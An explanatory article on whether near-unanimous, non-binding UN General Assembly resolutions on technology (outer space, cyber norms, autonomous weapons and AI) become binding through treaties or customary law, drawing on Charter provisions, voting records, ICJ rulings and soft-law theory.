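# Do Near-Unanimous, Non-Binding UN Resolutions on Technology Become Binding Rules?

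## What a General Assembly resolution is and what can become of it

All 193 member states of the United Nations sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. The Assembly has dealt with new technology since its first resolution, which called in 1946 for "the elimination from national armaments of atomic weapons", according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Resolutions on spacecraft followed in the 1960s and on computer networks from 1998. Since 2023 the Assembly has also taken up artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated.

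Many of these texts passed near-unanimously, meaning without a vote or with no more than about ten states against. Passing did not by itself make them binding. Lawyers call such texts soft law, written norms that states agree to but that create no legal obligation. Some were followed within a few years by a treaty with much the same content. When a rule moves from a non-binding text into binding law, this is known as hardening. Other texts influenced governments and companies without becoming law, and some had almost no effect. The vote count alone does not explain why the outcomes differed.

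### What the Charter allows

*Chapter IV* of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets out the General Assembly's powers. Article 10 allows the Assembly to make recommendations to states on any matter within the scope of the Charter, and Article 11 specifically mentions disarmament and the regulation of armaments. Under Article 13, the Assembly also starts studies and makes recommendations to encourage "the progressive development of international law and its codification". This is the closest the Charter comes to giving it a law-making role. The Assembly may help prepare law, but each state decides whether to accept it. Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks it to.

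The Assembly can make binding decisions on the UN's internal affairs. Under Article 17, it approves the budget and sets each member's share. It approved USD 3.45 billion for 2026, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. A member that falls two full years behind on its payments loses its vote under Article 19, unless the Assembly excuses it. The Assembly also elects members of other UN organs and, under Article 22, creates subsidiary bodies.

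The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and in Article 25 of the Charter all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. According to the UN guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and only Council resolutions can be binding.

The Assembly's internal powers matter for technology because they allow it to set up a committee or a conference, pay for it and instruct it to draft a treaty. This instruction, called a negotiating mandate, commits the UN to the work, but any government can stay away or refuse to sign. If the Assembly did not create the forum, it can only ask, and the forum may decline. In December 2025, for example, it called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty whose parties decide by consensus, to work towards finishing the elements of an instrument on autonomous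 weapons "with a view to future negotiations".

### From draft to resolution

A resolution usually begins with one government, the sponsor, which writes a text and invites others to co-sponsor it. The United Nations' *Action Phase* describes the next steps. The sponsor submits, or tables, the draft, and the Secretariat issues it in six languages under a number containing the letter L. The draft A/C.1/80/L.41, for instance, was the forty-first before the First Committee in the Assembly's eightieth session. Negotiation may come before or after tabling. Sponsors can revise their text, and other states can propose amendments and put them to a vote. If carrying out the resolution would cost money, the Secretary-General must attach an estimate.

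Most drafts on weapons and security go first to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, to which every member state belongs. Its 2026 session ran from 5 October to 6 November, according to UNODA's *General Assembly First Committee eighty-first session 2026* (2026). The committee's vote decides only what it recommends to the full Assembly, or plenary. A draft becomes a resolution only if the plenary adopts it, some weeks later. Some texts, such as the civilian AI resolutions of 2024, go straight to the plenary.

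Resolution 80/57 is the fifty-seventh resolution of the General Assembly's eightieth session. Older resolutions have a running number followed by the session in Roman numerals. Resolution 1962 (XVIII), on outer space, has a number that looks like a year, but it dates from 1963.

Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote, on the whole text or on a single paragraph, and the record then shows how each state voted. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. A text can therefore pass easily even when many states abstain. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. A text that year on security assurances for states without nuclear weapons received 120 votes in favour and none against, with 60 abstentions. Counting only the "no"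 votes would make both look near-unanimous, so abstentions need to be reported too.

Delegations may also explain their votes, and these statements are often more informative than the totals, which can show that a country changed its vote but not why. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, objecting that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path", as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reported.

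### Why committee and plenary counts differ

News reports often give a resolution's committee vote count, while legal writing often gives the plenary count, so two correct accounts of the same resolution can disagree. The votes on autonomous weapons show by how much. For 2023, *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) gives the committee count and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) gives the plenary count. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the 2024 committee count, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives both counts for 2025.

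| Year | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) | States taking part, committee and plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 177 and 167 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 177 and 184 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 169 and 177 |

Support fell every year in the committee votes, but in the plenary votes it rose by fourteen and then fell by two. Attendance accounts for most of this difference. The last column changes by seven to ten states between the two meetings, and the "yes" column changes with it. In 2024 the plenary gained "yes" votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Small missions cannot staff every meeting, and in 2025 the plenary dealt with more than sixty First Committee texts in one morning. Some governments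 do change their minds between October and December, but a ten-vote change is not evidence of that unless one knows which states' votes changed.

Votes on individual paragraphs should be read with the same care. In the 2025 plenary, the most contested paragraph of the autonomous weapons text received 138 votes in favour, compared with 164 for the whole text. Much of the gap is explained by the fact that twenty fewer states took part in the paragraph vote. But abstentions also doubled, from 7 to 14, so some states were reluctant to support that paragraph.

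### What a consensus can hide

The Assembly adopts a text by consensus when no state asks for a vote. The UN estimates that roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass this way. In its guidance, the UN explicitly distinguishes consensus from unanimity, since states may join a consensus and keep their reservations.

According to United Nations guidance on procedure, a government with considerable objections to a text may let it pass without a vote because the great majority wants it, even though that government would find it hard to vote in favour. Supporters then have a motive to avoid a vote, which would bring the doubts into the open. The preference for consensus also affects the wording, because one formal objection is enough to block consensus. Each delegation therefore has something close to a veto and can trade it for concessions, so a text may end up with no opponents because it would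 require little of any government.

The 2025 session has several examples. Russia asked for a vote on one paragraph of a text about a special session on disarmament. The plenary kept the paragraph by 160 to 1, with 6 abstentions, and then adopted the whole text without a vote. That year's resolution on the security of information technology also passed without a vote, although Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Israel and the United States spoke to explain their positions. United Nations meeting coverage shows that in the budget debate that December, the Assembly voted down two amendments, one by 84 to 14 with 53 abstentions, and then adopted sixteen draft resolutions without a vote.

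It is also a mistake to read a vote as a sign of deep division. From 2022 to 2025 the First Committee adopted a yearly text on the illicit trade in small arms by consensus. The United States alone ended that consensus on 29 October 2026 by opposing the text. The committee adopted it by 178 votes to 1 with no abstentions, according to the Japanese news report *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

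How often texts pass without a vote also varies by committee. Only 14 of the 63 First Committee texts of 2025 did so, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. That is 22%, compared with about 80% for the Assembly as a whole. A consensus text on civilian AI and a contested text on weapons thus differ partly because states negotiated them in different committees.

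According to UN guidance, consensus is worth the effort because states that did not vote for a text are less likely to carry it out. This is plausible, but the guidance offers no data for it. It also does not address which states dissent. Russia and the United States were among the six states that voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. These leading states hold most of the capability a rule would restrict, so their lack of support matters more than that of states picked at random.

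### Four outcomes

The clearest outcome is a treaty, a binding text on the same subject that takes over the substance of the resolution. It is easy to recognise because states open it for signature on a known date and readers can compare its wording with the resolution's. The list of parties matters as much as the text. By October 2025 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed.

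A rule can also become part of customary international law, the binding, unwritten rules that arise from state practice. For this to happen, states must generally follow the rule and believe that the law requires them to, a belief called *opinio juris*. The signs that a rule has become custom are that courts apply it as such and that governments accuse others who violate it of breaking the law rather than of behaving badly. A resolution can be evidence of *opinio juris*, but it is seldom conclusive.

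Uptake is the use of a norm in national law, licensing, technical standards or state conduct while the norm itself remains non-binding. The UN's space office, UNOOSA, says that many provisions of the Assembly's space resolutions "have become widely accepted by the international space community". Because this is a UN office describing UN texts, the claim needs independent confirmation. Better evidence would be a national regulator refusing a licence to an operator who ignores the norm.

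The last possible outcome, little or no effect, is the hardest to establish because the only evidence for it is the failure to find an effect. Repetition is a warning sign, and sponsors bring many resolutions back each year with few changes. In 2025 the Assembly was still urging an early start to work on a draft space weapons treaty that China and Russia had introduced in 2008.

The outcomes can overlap. A rule may enter national licensing requirements first and a treaty later, and one resolution may contain ten rules with different outcomes. It therefore makes sense to classify each rule separately, by the strongest legal form it has reached, and to note any uptake alongside.

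There is no established standard for how long to wait before judging a case, but past intervals give some guidance. The time from the main resolution to the finished treaty text was about three years for outer space (1963 to 1967), over six for the arms trade (2006 to 2013), seven for the spread of nuclear weapons (1961 to 1968) and twelve for the deep seabed (1970 to 1982). Success can be recorded as soon as it happens, but a verdict of "no treaty" or "no effect" is fair only after about ten years. Even then it is provisional, since the seabed treaty took twelve. The cyber norms of 2015 can therefore be judged now, but the first autonomous weapons resolution can't be until the end of 2033. In November 2026 states discussing those weapons agreed only on more talks and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree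 to more talks* (2026). That is a poor sign, but it comes less than three years after the first resolution.

### Sequence and cause

Whether a resolution helped to cause a later treaty depends on what governments would have done without the resolution. People often cite the dates as evidence, but these show only that the treaty came later.

A treaty can follow a resolution without being caused by it. Suppose that two rival powers privately conclude that a ban suits them both. They let a resolution pass unanimously, and three years later they sign a treaty. Both the vote and the treaty result from their earlier agreement. Sponsors also choose subjects on which they expect to win, so resolutions are concentrated on subjects where agreement was already near. Resolutions would therefore seem to produce treaties even if they had no effect.

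A resolution can also influence later rules by fixing wording that negotiators copy, opening a forum with a negotiating mandate, or making it embarrassing for a government that supported the resolution to refuse a binding rule. Drafting records can show that negotiators copied the language, but that proves only that they found it useful. Stronger evidence of influence would be a leading state that changed its position after the vote and whose officials cited the resolution as a reason, or a similar technology on which the Assembly adopted no resolution and states concluded no treaty.

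A resolution may have had an effect without leading to a treaty. It may even have helped to prevent one by satisfying the demand for action. Conduct that matches a resolution does not prove that the resolution caused it, since a satellite operator that limits its debris may be following a UN guideline or protecting its own satellites.

### The main resolutions

Votes are those of the plenary, in the order for–against–abstaining. An L number is that of the First Committee draft.

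| Subject | Number | Year | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | 1721 (XVI) | 1961 | Unanimous |
| Outer space | 1884 (XVIII) | 1963 | By acclamation |
| Outer space | 1962 (XVIII) | 1963 | Unanimous |
| Outer space | 37/92 | 1982 | 107–13–13 |
| Outer space | 47/68 | 1992 | Without a vote |
| Outer space | 62/217 | 2007 | Without a vote |
| Outer space | 77/41 | 2022 | 155–9–9 |
| Cyber norms | 53/70 | 1998 | Without a vote |
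| Cyber norms | 70/237 | 2015 | Without a vote |
| Cyber norms | 73/27 | 2018 | 119–46–14 |
| Autonomous weapons | 78/241 | 2023 | 152–4–11 |
| Autonomous weapons | 79/62 | 2024 | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80/57 | 2025 | 164–6–7 |
| AI, civilian | 78/265 | 2024 | Without a vote |
| AI, civilian | 78/311 | 2024 | Without a vote |
| AI, civilian | 79/325 | 2025 | Without a vote |
| AI, military | 79/239 | 2024 | 159–2–5 |
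| AI, military | A/C.1/80/L.46 | 2025 | 167–5–5 |
| AI, nuclear command | A/C.1/80/L.56 | 2025 | 118–9–44 |

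## When a resolution can count as law: courts and legal doctrine

A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation, but a rule written in one may still bind states without a new treaty. The resolution may be evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice. It may also restate an existing customary rule, or record how the parties to an existing treaty interpret that treaty. In all three cases the duty comes from the custom or the treaty, and the resolution only helps to prove it. The drafters of the UN Charter rejected the idea that resolutions could themselves be a source of law and, according to *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability* (Ramsden, 2021), member states have not taken it up since.

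### Custom and the reading of treaties

The UN's International Law Commission is a body of experts whom the Assembly elects to study and codify international law. Under its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), lawyers identifying custom must look separately for evidence that states follow a practice and evidence that they believe the law requires it. Rolling out a red carpet for a visiting head of state is only a habit, because nobody thinks the law requires it. A belief that no practice supports is "mere aspiration".

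A resolution can be evidence that states believe a rule is law, because governments that vote for a statement of law may be showing that they accept it. State practice may still be developing at that point. The case is simpler when the rule predates the resolution. In 1946 the Assembly affirmed in resolution 96 (I) that genocide was a crime under international law. Ramsden recounts that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, later treated the principle as binding even on states with no treaty obligation. The Genocide Convention added more specific duties. Older rules seldom address a new technology specifically, so a resolution about one can usually restate only general rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

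The treaty route rests on Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on making and interpreting treaties. Anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. Every member of the General Assembly is a party to the UN Charter, so a resolution that all of them support can be an agreed interpretation of it. At the founding conference in 1945, delegates accepted that each UN organ would interpret the Charter in the course of its work, but that an interpretation would not be binding if it was not "generally acceptable". Some writers conclude from this that a generally accepted interpretation is binding.

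UN practice has changed how a Charter rule works. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a Security Council decision, even though the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members for most decisions. UN members came to accept this practice, and the International Court of Justice relied on their acceptance in 1971.

This route applies only where a treaty already covers the subject and its parties agree on the reading. The Assembly has declared several times that using nuclear weapons would violate the Charter, but the International Court of Justice (1996) found in its advisory opinion on those weapons that the Charter neither expressly prohibits nor permits any specific weapon. A large Assembly majority would also not settle how to read a specialised treaty such as the CCW, because the treaty's parties are a smaller group than the Assembly's members. One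 would have to check whether those parties agreed.

### Cheng's argument for "instant" custom

In 1965 the international lawyer Bin Cheng published an article asking whether the Assembly's space resolutions had instantly created customary law. The article is the usual starting point for the claim that a unanimous vote can make law. *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later* (Mejía-Lemos, 2015) sets out the propositions behind it, which fit together as follows.

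1. International law has no legislature above the states. Its rules bind because states have consented to them, recognised them or acquiesced in them.
2. What makes a custom binding is therefore *opinio juris*. Practice helps to prove that states hold the belief and what the rule contains, but it is not a separate requirement.
3. States can come to share a belief quickly. If custom does not need practice, it does not need the years that practice takes to build up.
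4. An Assembly resolution has no binding force, but it can be evidence that states now share the belief.
5. Whether a particular resolution is such evidence depends on what it says and on what governments meant by supporting it.

Cheng then applied this to the space resolutions and concluded that they were "non-binding standards", even for the states that had voted for them. In another 1965 essay, he wrote that the ban on claiming celestial bodies "may in time" become custom if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it. He accepted the genocide resolution as a finding of existing law, but not resolution 95 (I) on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, because he thought the latter lacked consensus. People who cite Cheng for the view that the 1963 space declaration was instantly law therefore have his conclusion backwards. He was later sceptical of the phrase "instant custom" too.

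The usual objection is that custom without practice is a contradiction. Krivokapić, in *On the Issue of So-Called "Instant" Customs in International Law*, argues that a rule which appears instantly goes against the nature of custom. Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, called the idea "the ultimate contradiction in terms". The International Law Commission also rejected it. According to the United Nations commentary, neither states nor the case law have adopted theories that drop one of the two elements, practice and belief. Mejía-Lemos also rejects instant custom, less because of the speed than because the evidence does not support the claim that belief is enough on its own.

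One reply is that a resolution may contain both practice and acceptance as law, because governments act when they negotiate, vote and explain their votes. *Distinguishing the Legal Bindingness and Normative Content of Customary International Law*, from the European Society of International Law, describes how legal scholars disagree about this. Anthony D'Amato and Jean d'Aspremont hold that words cannot be practice except where the rule is about words, while Michael Akehurst thought it artificial to separate what states do from what they claim. The International Law Commission sided with Akehurst and accepts verbal acts as practice. But a vote does not automatically pass the Commission's test, which requires separate findings that there is a general practice and that states accept it as law.

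Another reply is that custom can form very fast when practice exists. Lee and Freeland (2003), in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, quote Judge Manfred Lachs on the first satellites. He said that the launching states asked nobody for permission to pass over other countries, nobody protested, and freedom of movement in space became law "within a remarkably short period of time". The Commission agrees that custom needs no fixed duration. But Lachs was describing real launches and the reactions of governments that knew about them, so his example doesn't show that custom can form without practice.

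The disagreement is about why state practice matters. If practice only shows what states believe, a clear statement could replace it. The critics have a stronger case if practice also shows whether states mean what they say. Voting for a rule places little burden on a state, and governments often vote for political reasons. The Commission gives more weight to conduct that goes against a state's clear interests or burdens it heavily, because such conduct is more likely to come from a sense of legal duty.

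Lawyers have also taken positions between these two. Stephen Schwebel, writing as a legal adviser at the US State Department, thought a resolution could be evidence of custom only in exceptional cases, when it was meant to declare the law, all members supported it, and states observed it. Judge Kōtarō Tanaka thought a series of resolutions could gradually build a custom. Louis Sohn went furthest, writing that unanimous or nearly unanimous declarations establish new rules for all states. The case law is closer to Schwebel's and Tanaka's views than to Sohn's.

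### What the International Court of Justice has held

In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for arming rebels, the contras, and mining its ports. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter directly, so it had to decide whether custom also banned the use of force and intervention. In its 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the Court treated governments' consent to certain resolutions as evidence of *opinio juris*, to be used "with all due caution". The main one was resolution 2625 (XXV), a declaration on friendly relations between states that the Assembly had adopted by consensus in 1970. Consenting to such a text could mean accepting that the rules in it were valid. The judges also noted that the United States had helped to bring the declaration about and had not objected to it.

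Lee and Freeland describe the Court as having relied "almost exclusively" on Assembly resolutions in stating this law. That makes Nicaragua the ruling in which the Court gave resolutions the most weight, but nearly every state had already accepted the ban on force by joining the UN, and the resolution restated and developed that ban. The judgment does not show that a resolution could carry the same weight for a rule that appears in no treaty.

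In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had adopted a long series of resolutions since 1961 calling their use illegal, and some governments argued that the series proved a customary ban. The Court accepted that resolutions can have "normative value" and can provide evidence that states are coming to regard a rule as law. Whether a particular resolution does so depends on its content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it, and whether states regard its rule as law. A series of resolutions may show this belief developing over time.

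The nuclear resolutions did not meet this test. Several had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so they showed deep concern but no shared belief that the law already banned these weapons. The judges also found evidence against an existing ban in the wording. In the 1961 resolution the Assembly had applied general rules of war to nuclear weapons, which it would not have needed to do if a specific ban had existed. It also asked states every year to conclude a treaty banning the use of nuclear weapons, which the Court read as a desire for a new prohibition.

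State conduct was no clearer. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and supporters of a ban saw this as state practice against using such weapons. The nuclear powers replied that they had always reserved the right to use them, and that the circumstances that might justify doing so had fortunately not arisen. The Court found only a "nascent" belief that using the weapons was illegal, and found that the continuing policy of deterrence hindered that belief. The Assembly had repeated its resolution for more than thirty years without overcoming the nuclear powers' resistance. The general laws of war still applied to nuclear weapons, and they also apply to newer weapons, whether or not the Assembly has adopted a resolution about them.

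The third case concerned the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain separated from its colony Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion on whether the decolonisation had been lawful. *Separation of the Chagos* (2019) relied heavily on resolution 1514 (XV) of 1960, on the independence of colonial peoples. The Court found that the resolution was formally a recommendation but declared an existing customary right to self-determination. It concluded that the separation was unlawful because it did not rest on the free will of the people concerned.

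The Assembly had adopted resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. Britain, France, Portugal and other colonial powers were among those that abstained. The Court did not treat the abstentions as fatal, though the nuclear opinion might suggest otherwise, because none of the abstaining states had contested the right to self-determination itself. Some had said they abstained because of the time independence would take. The resolution was also worded as a rule, affirming that "all peoples have the right to self-determination". State practice was extensive too, as 18 countries became independent in 1960 and another 28 territories followed during the decade.

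The Chagos opinion came 58 years after the resolution. The judges held that they could rely on later texts that confirmed or interpreted earlier rules, and cited two human rights treaties of 1966 and the declaration of 1970. A lawyer advising a government in 1961 would have had none of these texts. Many resolutions look more like law in hindsight because the ones people still cite are those that later practice followed.

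### The Commission's test

The Commission turned this case law into a general test in Conclusion 12 of its 2018 text. A resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may be evidence of a rule's existence and content, or contribute to the rule's development. A provision in a resolution reflects custom only if it corresponds to a general practice that states accept as law. The test applies to each provision separately, so a resolution may reflect custom only in part.

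The United Nations commentary explains how to judge whether a resolution reflects customary law. The first consideration is the exact wording, including whether the text refers to international law and which terms the drafters chose or avoided. The negotiations and explanations of vote come next, since they may show whether governments meant to recognise a legal rule or only to support a policy. The size of the majority also matters, and resolutions that attract negative votes or abstentions are "unlikely" to reflect custom. Finally, one has to compare the provision with what states do. If state practice is absent, inconsistent or different from the provision, the provision cannot be evidence of a customary rule.

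This is a stricter standard than near-unanimity. The autonomous weapons resolution of 2025 passed by a very large majority, but its few negative votes and abstentions count against it under this standard. Texts that the Assembly adopts by consensus avoid that problem, but governments can still dissociate themselves from the consensus, and the Commission treats such statements as evidence against acceptance. The Chagos opinion shows that abstentions do not always rule out acceptance. Their weight depends on whether the abstaining governments rejected the rule or objected to something else.

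### Specially affected states and persistent objectors

Which states dissent matters as well as how many. Practice has to be widespread and representative, and lawyers must ask whether the "specially affected" states have taken part in it. These are the states most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. In the United Nations commentary's examples, the customary law of navigation cannot be determined without looking at what coastal states and the states that register ships do, and a rule on foreign investment depends on the practice of both the countries that export capital and those that receive it.

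The states that use a technology matter because their conduct makes up most of the practice. A country with no space programme can vote for a rule on launching satellites, but it can't follow or break that rule. If the few countries that launch satellites reject the rule, there may be almost no practice in its favour, even if 150 countries voted for it.

The category overlaps with that of the leading states but is wider, and the Commission says it does not depend on a state's power. In the investment example, countries that receive investment count as well as those that export it. By the same reasoning, countries where others are likely to use autonomous weapons would count alongside those that build them, so the builders could not claim that only their views mattered. The builders could still prevent a custom from forming by refusing to follow the rule.

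A state can also exempt itself from a custom that forms despite its objection. To qualify as a persistent objector, it must object while the rule is still emerging, and the exemption lasts only as long as it maintains the objection. Under the Commission's Conclusion 15, the state must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and repeat it when silence would suggest that it had given up. The Commission left open how this applies to peremptory norms, the small group of rules from which no state may depart.

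Some governments that fought the spread of the twelve-mile territorial sea wanted to keep a narrower limit as the general rule, and were also determined that nobody should enforce a wider one against them. Enough objections of this kind stop a custom from forming, but an isolated objection protects only the state that makes it.

To be a persistent objector, a state must unambiguously reject the rule itself. A single vote against a resolution may not be enough, since the government may dislike the forum, the cost or an unrelated paragraph. A government that lets a text pass in silence may find later that the rule has become law and that it is too late to object, so governments have a legal reason to explain their position even when they join a consensus.

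### The 1963 space declaration as it stood in 1965

Resolution 1962 (XVIII), the outer space declaration that the Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1963, is a good case for the Commission's test. In mid-1965 no space treaty existed, so the declaration could bind only through custom or as a reading of the Charter. The Commission wrote its test much later, but meant it to describe the method states and courts already used.

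The wording is ambiguous about whether the principles are binding. The title refers to "legal principles", and several of the nine paragraphs use the language of obligation. But the sentence introducing them provides only that states "should be guided by" the principles, a phrase typical of recommendations.

The negotiating record is also mixed. Lee and Freeland report positive statements by almost all government representatives. But in April 1963 the Soviet delegate had recommended starting with resolutions because they allowed unanimity without losing flexibility. Ramsden quotes the delegate as saying, "Full legal form could be developed later". This suggests that one of the two main space powers saw a resolution as a step before binding law.

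The declaration had as much support as a resolution can have. No state voted against it or abstained, and the United States and the Soviet Union, the states most involved in space activity, were both in favour. There was no sign of a persistent objector.

Practice is the difficult part, and it differed from one principle to another.

| Principle in the 1963 declaration | Practice by mid-1965 | Result under the Commission's test |
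|---|---|---|
| All states may freely explore and use space | Satellites had passed over other countries since 1957 without protest | Probably custom |
| No state may claim space or celestial bodies as territory | No state had made a claim, but none could yet have occupied any territory | Strong evidence of belief, little practice |
| Launching states are liable for damage | Few occasions for a claim | Not established |
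| States must return astronauts who land on their territory | No crew had landed in a foreign country | Not established |

The ban on territorial claims raises the same difficulty as the non-use of nuclear weapons. The Commission accepts inaction as practice only when it is deliberate, and a state that could not have held territory on the Moon gave up little by not claiming it. The superpowers' votes were better evidence here than those of the nuclear powers in 1996, because both superpowers had accepted the rule without reserving a right to break it, but nobody had yet tested the rule. On the Commission's approach, most of the declaration was a promising statement of principles in 1965, and state conduct clearly supported only the freedom to use space.

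Lee and Freeland are more willing to find customary law in the declaration. They think it probably codified customary principles that states had accepted during the negotiations, and that freedom of movement may have been law even earlier. Their evidence for the other principles is mainly what delegates said, so the disagreement is about how much state conduct is required beyond the debates. Cheng thought that states' belief that a rule is law could be enough without conduct, but he did not find that belief in the resolutions. The dispute soon mattered less because the 1967 treaty put nearly the same principles into binding form.

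### What case law cannot measure

Legal doctrine covers when a resolution may count as law, but not how often this happens. The International Court of Justice considers a resolution only if a case depends on it. The court can decide disputes only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it gives advisory opinions only when a UN body asks for one. Resolutions that nobody followed seldom reach the court, because no government has much reason to rely on them. The three rulings are therefore a small and unusual group, and a success rate can't be calculated from them.

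These rulings are also a poor guide to new technology. The customs that the Court recognised in 1986 and 2019 concerned force and self-determination, on which the Charter already had provisions and states had decades of practice. In the one ruling about a technology, nuclear weapons, the Court did not recognise a custom. A rule on a recent invention usually starts with little practice, and the states that hold the invention may want to stay free to use it. Court rulings cover very little of what governments did after near-unanimous votes, so they are weak evidence of whether such rules tend to gain practice or a treaty.

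## Why states choose binding or non-binding rules: the theories and their predictions

Few disputes about new technology reach a court, so whether a rule becomes binding depends mostly on what governments decide to negotiate. International lawyers and political scientists explain that decision in several ways. Their evidence comes mostly from agreements on trade, banking, the environment and weapons rather than from General Assembly resolutions. Their explanations still help identify what to look for in a resolution's history, though they contradict each other on some points.

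### Law as a matter of degree

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that states choose how "hard" to make a rule along three scales, which Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) also adopts. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds states. Precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. Fully hard law is high on all three, and world trade law comes closest to this. Abbott and Snidal call everything weaker "soft", including a binding treaty that is too vague to constrain anyone, so they use the term more broadly than most lawyers do. An Assembly resolution is low on obligation, but it can be precise, and it can delegate monitoring to a committee.

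Binding rules make promises more believable. A government that breaks one may face legal sanctions and damage its reputation, and a treaty often leads to domestic laws that citizens can invoke. But governments bargain longer and harder over binding texts, give up more freedom in sensitive areas, and have more difficulty changing the rules later. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect hard law where cooperation is very valuable and cheating would do serious harm. They expect soft law where there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is difficult, or some states would gain much more than others. An Assembly negotiation on a new technology usually meets several of these conditions, since many states take part and the technology's effects are still uncertain.

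A non-binding text may still lead to a treaty. Abbott and Snidal describe three paths to deeper cooperation: states can add detail to a broad framework treaty, add members to a treaty among a few countries, or turn a non-binding text into a binding one. But they also wrote that soft law, though sometimes a "way station to harder legalization", is often preferable in its own right. Because their theory allows both outcomes, it is hard to refute. It becomes more useful if we ask why states chose a non-binding text in a particular case. If they were uncertain about the technology, a treaty should become more likely as they gain experience with it, but that experience will make little difference if the obstacle was that a leading state's legislature would not ratify one.

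### What negotiators gain from a resolution

Boyle (1999), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law*, describes the practical advantages of a non-binding text. Governments agree more easily, and to more detailed provisions, when a breach has limited legal consequences. They can avoid parliamentary ratification and amend the text later by adopting another resolution. A resolution also shows the support of the whole membership at once, whereas a treaty may wait years for ratifications and attract reservations. Boyle notes that bypassing parliament has a drawback, because a government may need money, legislation or public support to carry out a policy.

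States need a treaty when they want to create a new organisation or compulsory dispute settlement. In 1998, the International Law Commission noted that a declaration could not contain the dispute settlement provisions of its draft on state responsibility. Boyle thinks the climate and biodiversity agreements of 1992 also had to be treaties, because they combined new law with detailed terms and new institutions. By this reasoning, states have a reason to go beyond a resolution if they want inspectors or a court, but may have none if they only want to agree on principles of conduct.

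Some non-binding guidelines have become treaties. By 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines that became the basis for a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted rapidly after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. A 1991 regional convention incorporated the UN Environment Programme's 1987 guidelines on environmental impact assessment. In both cases a permanent organisation had a text ready. The nuclear case also involved a disaster that made governments want a treaty quickly, so a ready text may not be enough. Boyle chose these examples to show how guidelines turn into treaties, so they aren't evidence of how often guidelines remain non-binding.

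Boyle's later *Interaction between Hard Law and Soft Law in United Nations Law-Making* lists five purposes for which the UN has used soft law. Only one is to help negotiate treaties; the others are to declare law, codify and develop it, interpret existing treaties, and supply subsidiary rules and standards. Boyle (2019), in *The choice of a treaty*, therefore warns against seeing treaties and soft law as strict alternatives.

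### Legal form and substance

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argues that an agreement is either legally binding or not. He separates this legal form from the agreement's substance, meaning how much a state must change its policies, and its structure, meaning the arrangements for monitoring states and penalising violations. Substance and structure vary by degree.

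Legally binding texts are not always demanding. Boyle describes the core articles of the 1992 climate convention as so cautious and obscure that they may create no real obligations. The 1988 Basel Accord, by contrast, set capital standards for banks, although the committee that negotiated it never intended its conclusions to have legal force. A treaty that follows a resolution may therefore change a rule's legal form without requiring more of states.

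If governments can adjust substance and monitoring, it is unclear why they should also care about legal form. Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, thinks binding form mainly signals a more serious promise. He argues that states that choose soft law accept less credibility because breaching a stronger commitment would harm them more. Raustiala (2008), in *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, replied that governments take great care over whether a text is binding. The title of the 1992 forest principles, for example, begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement".

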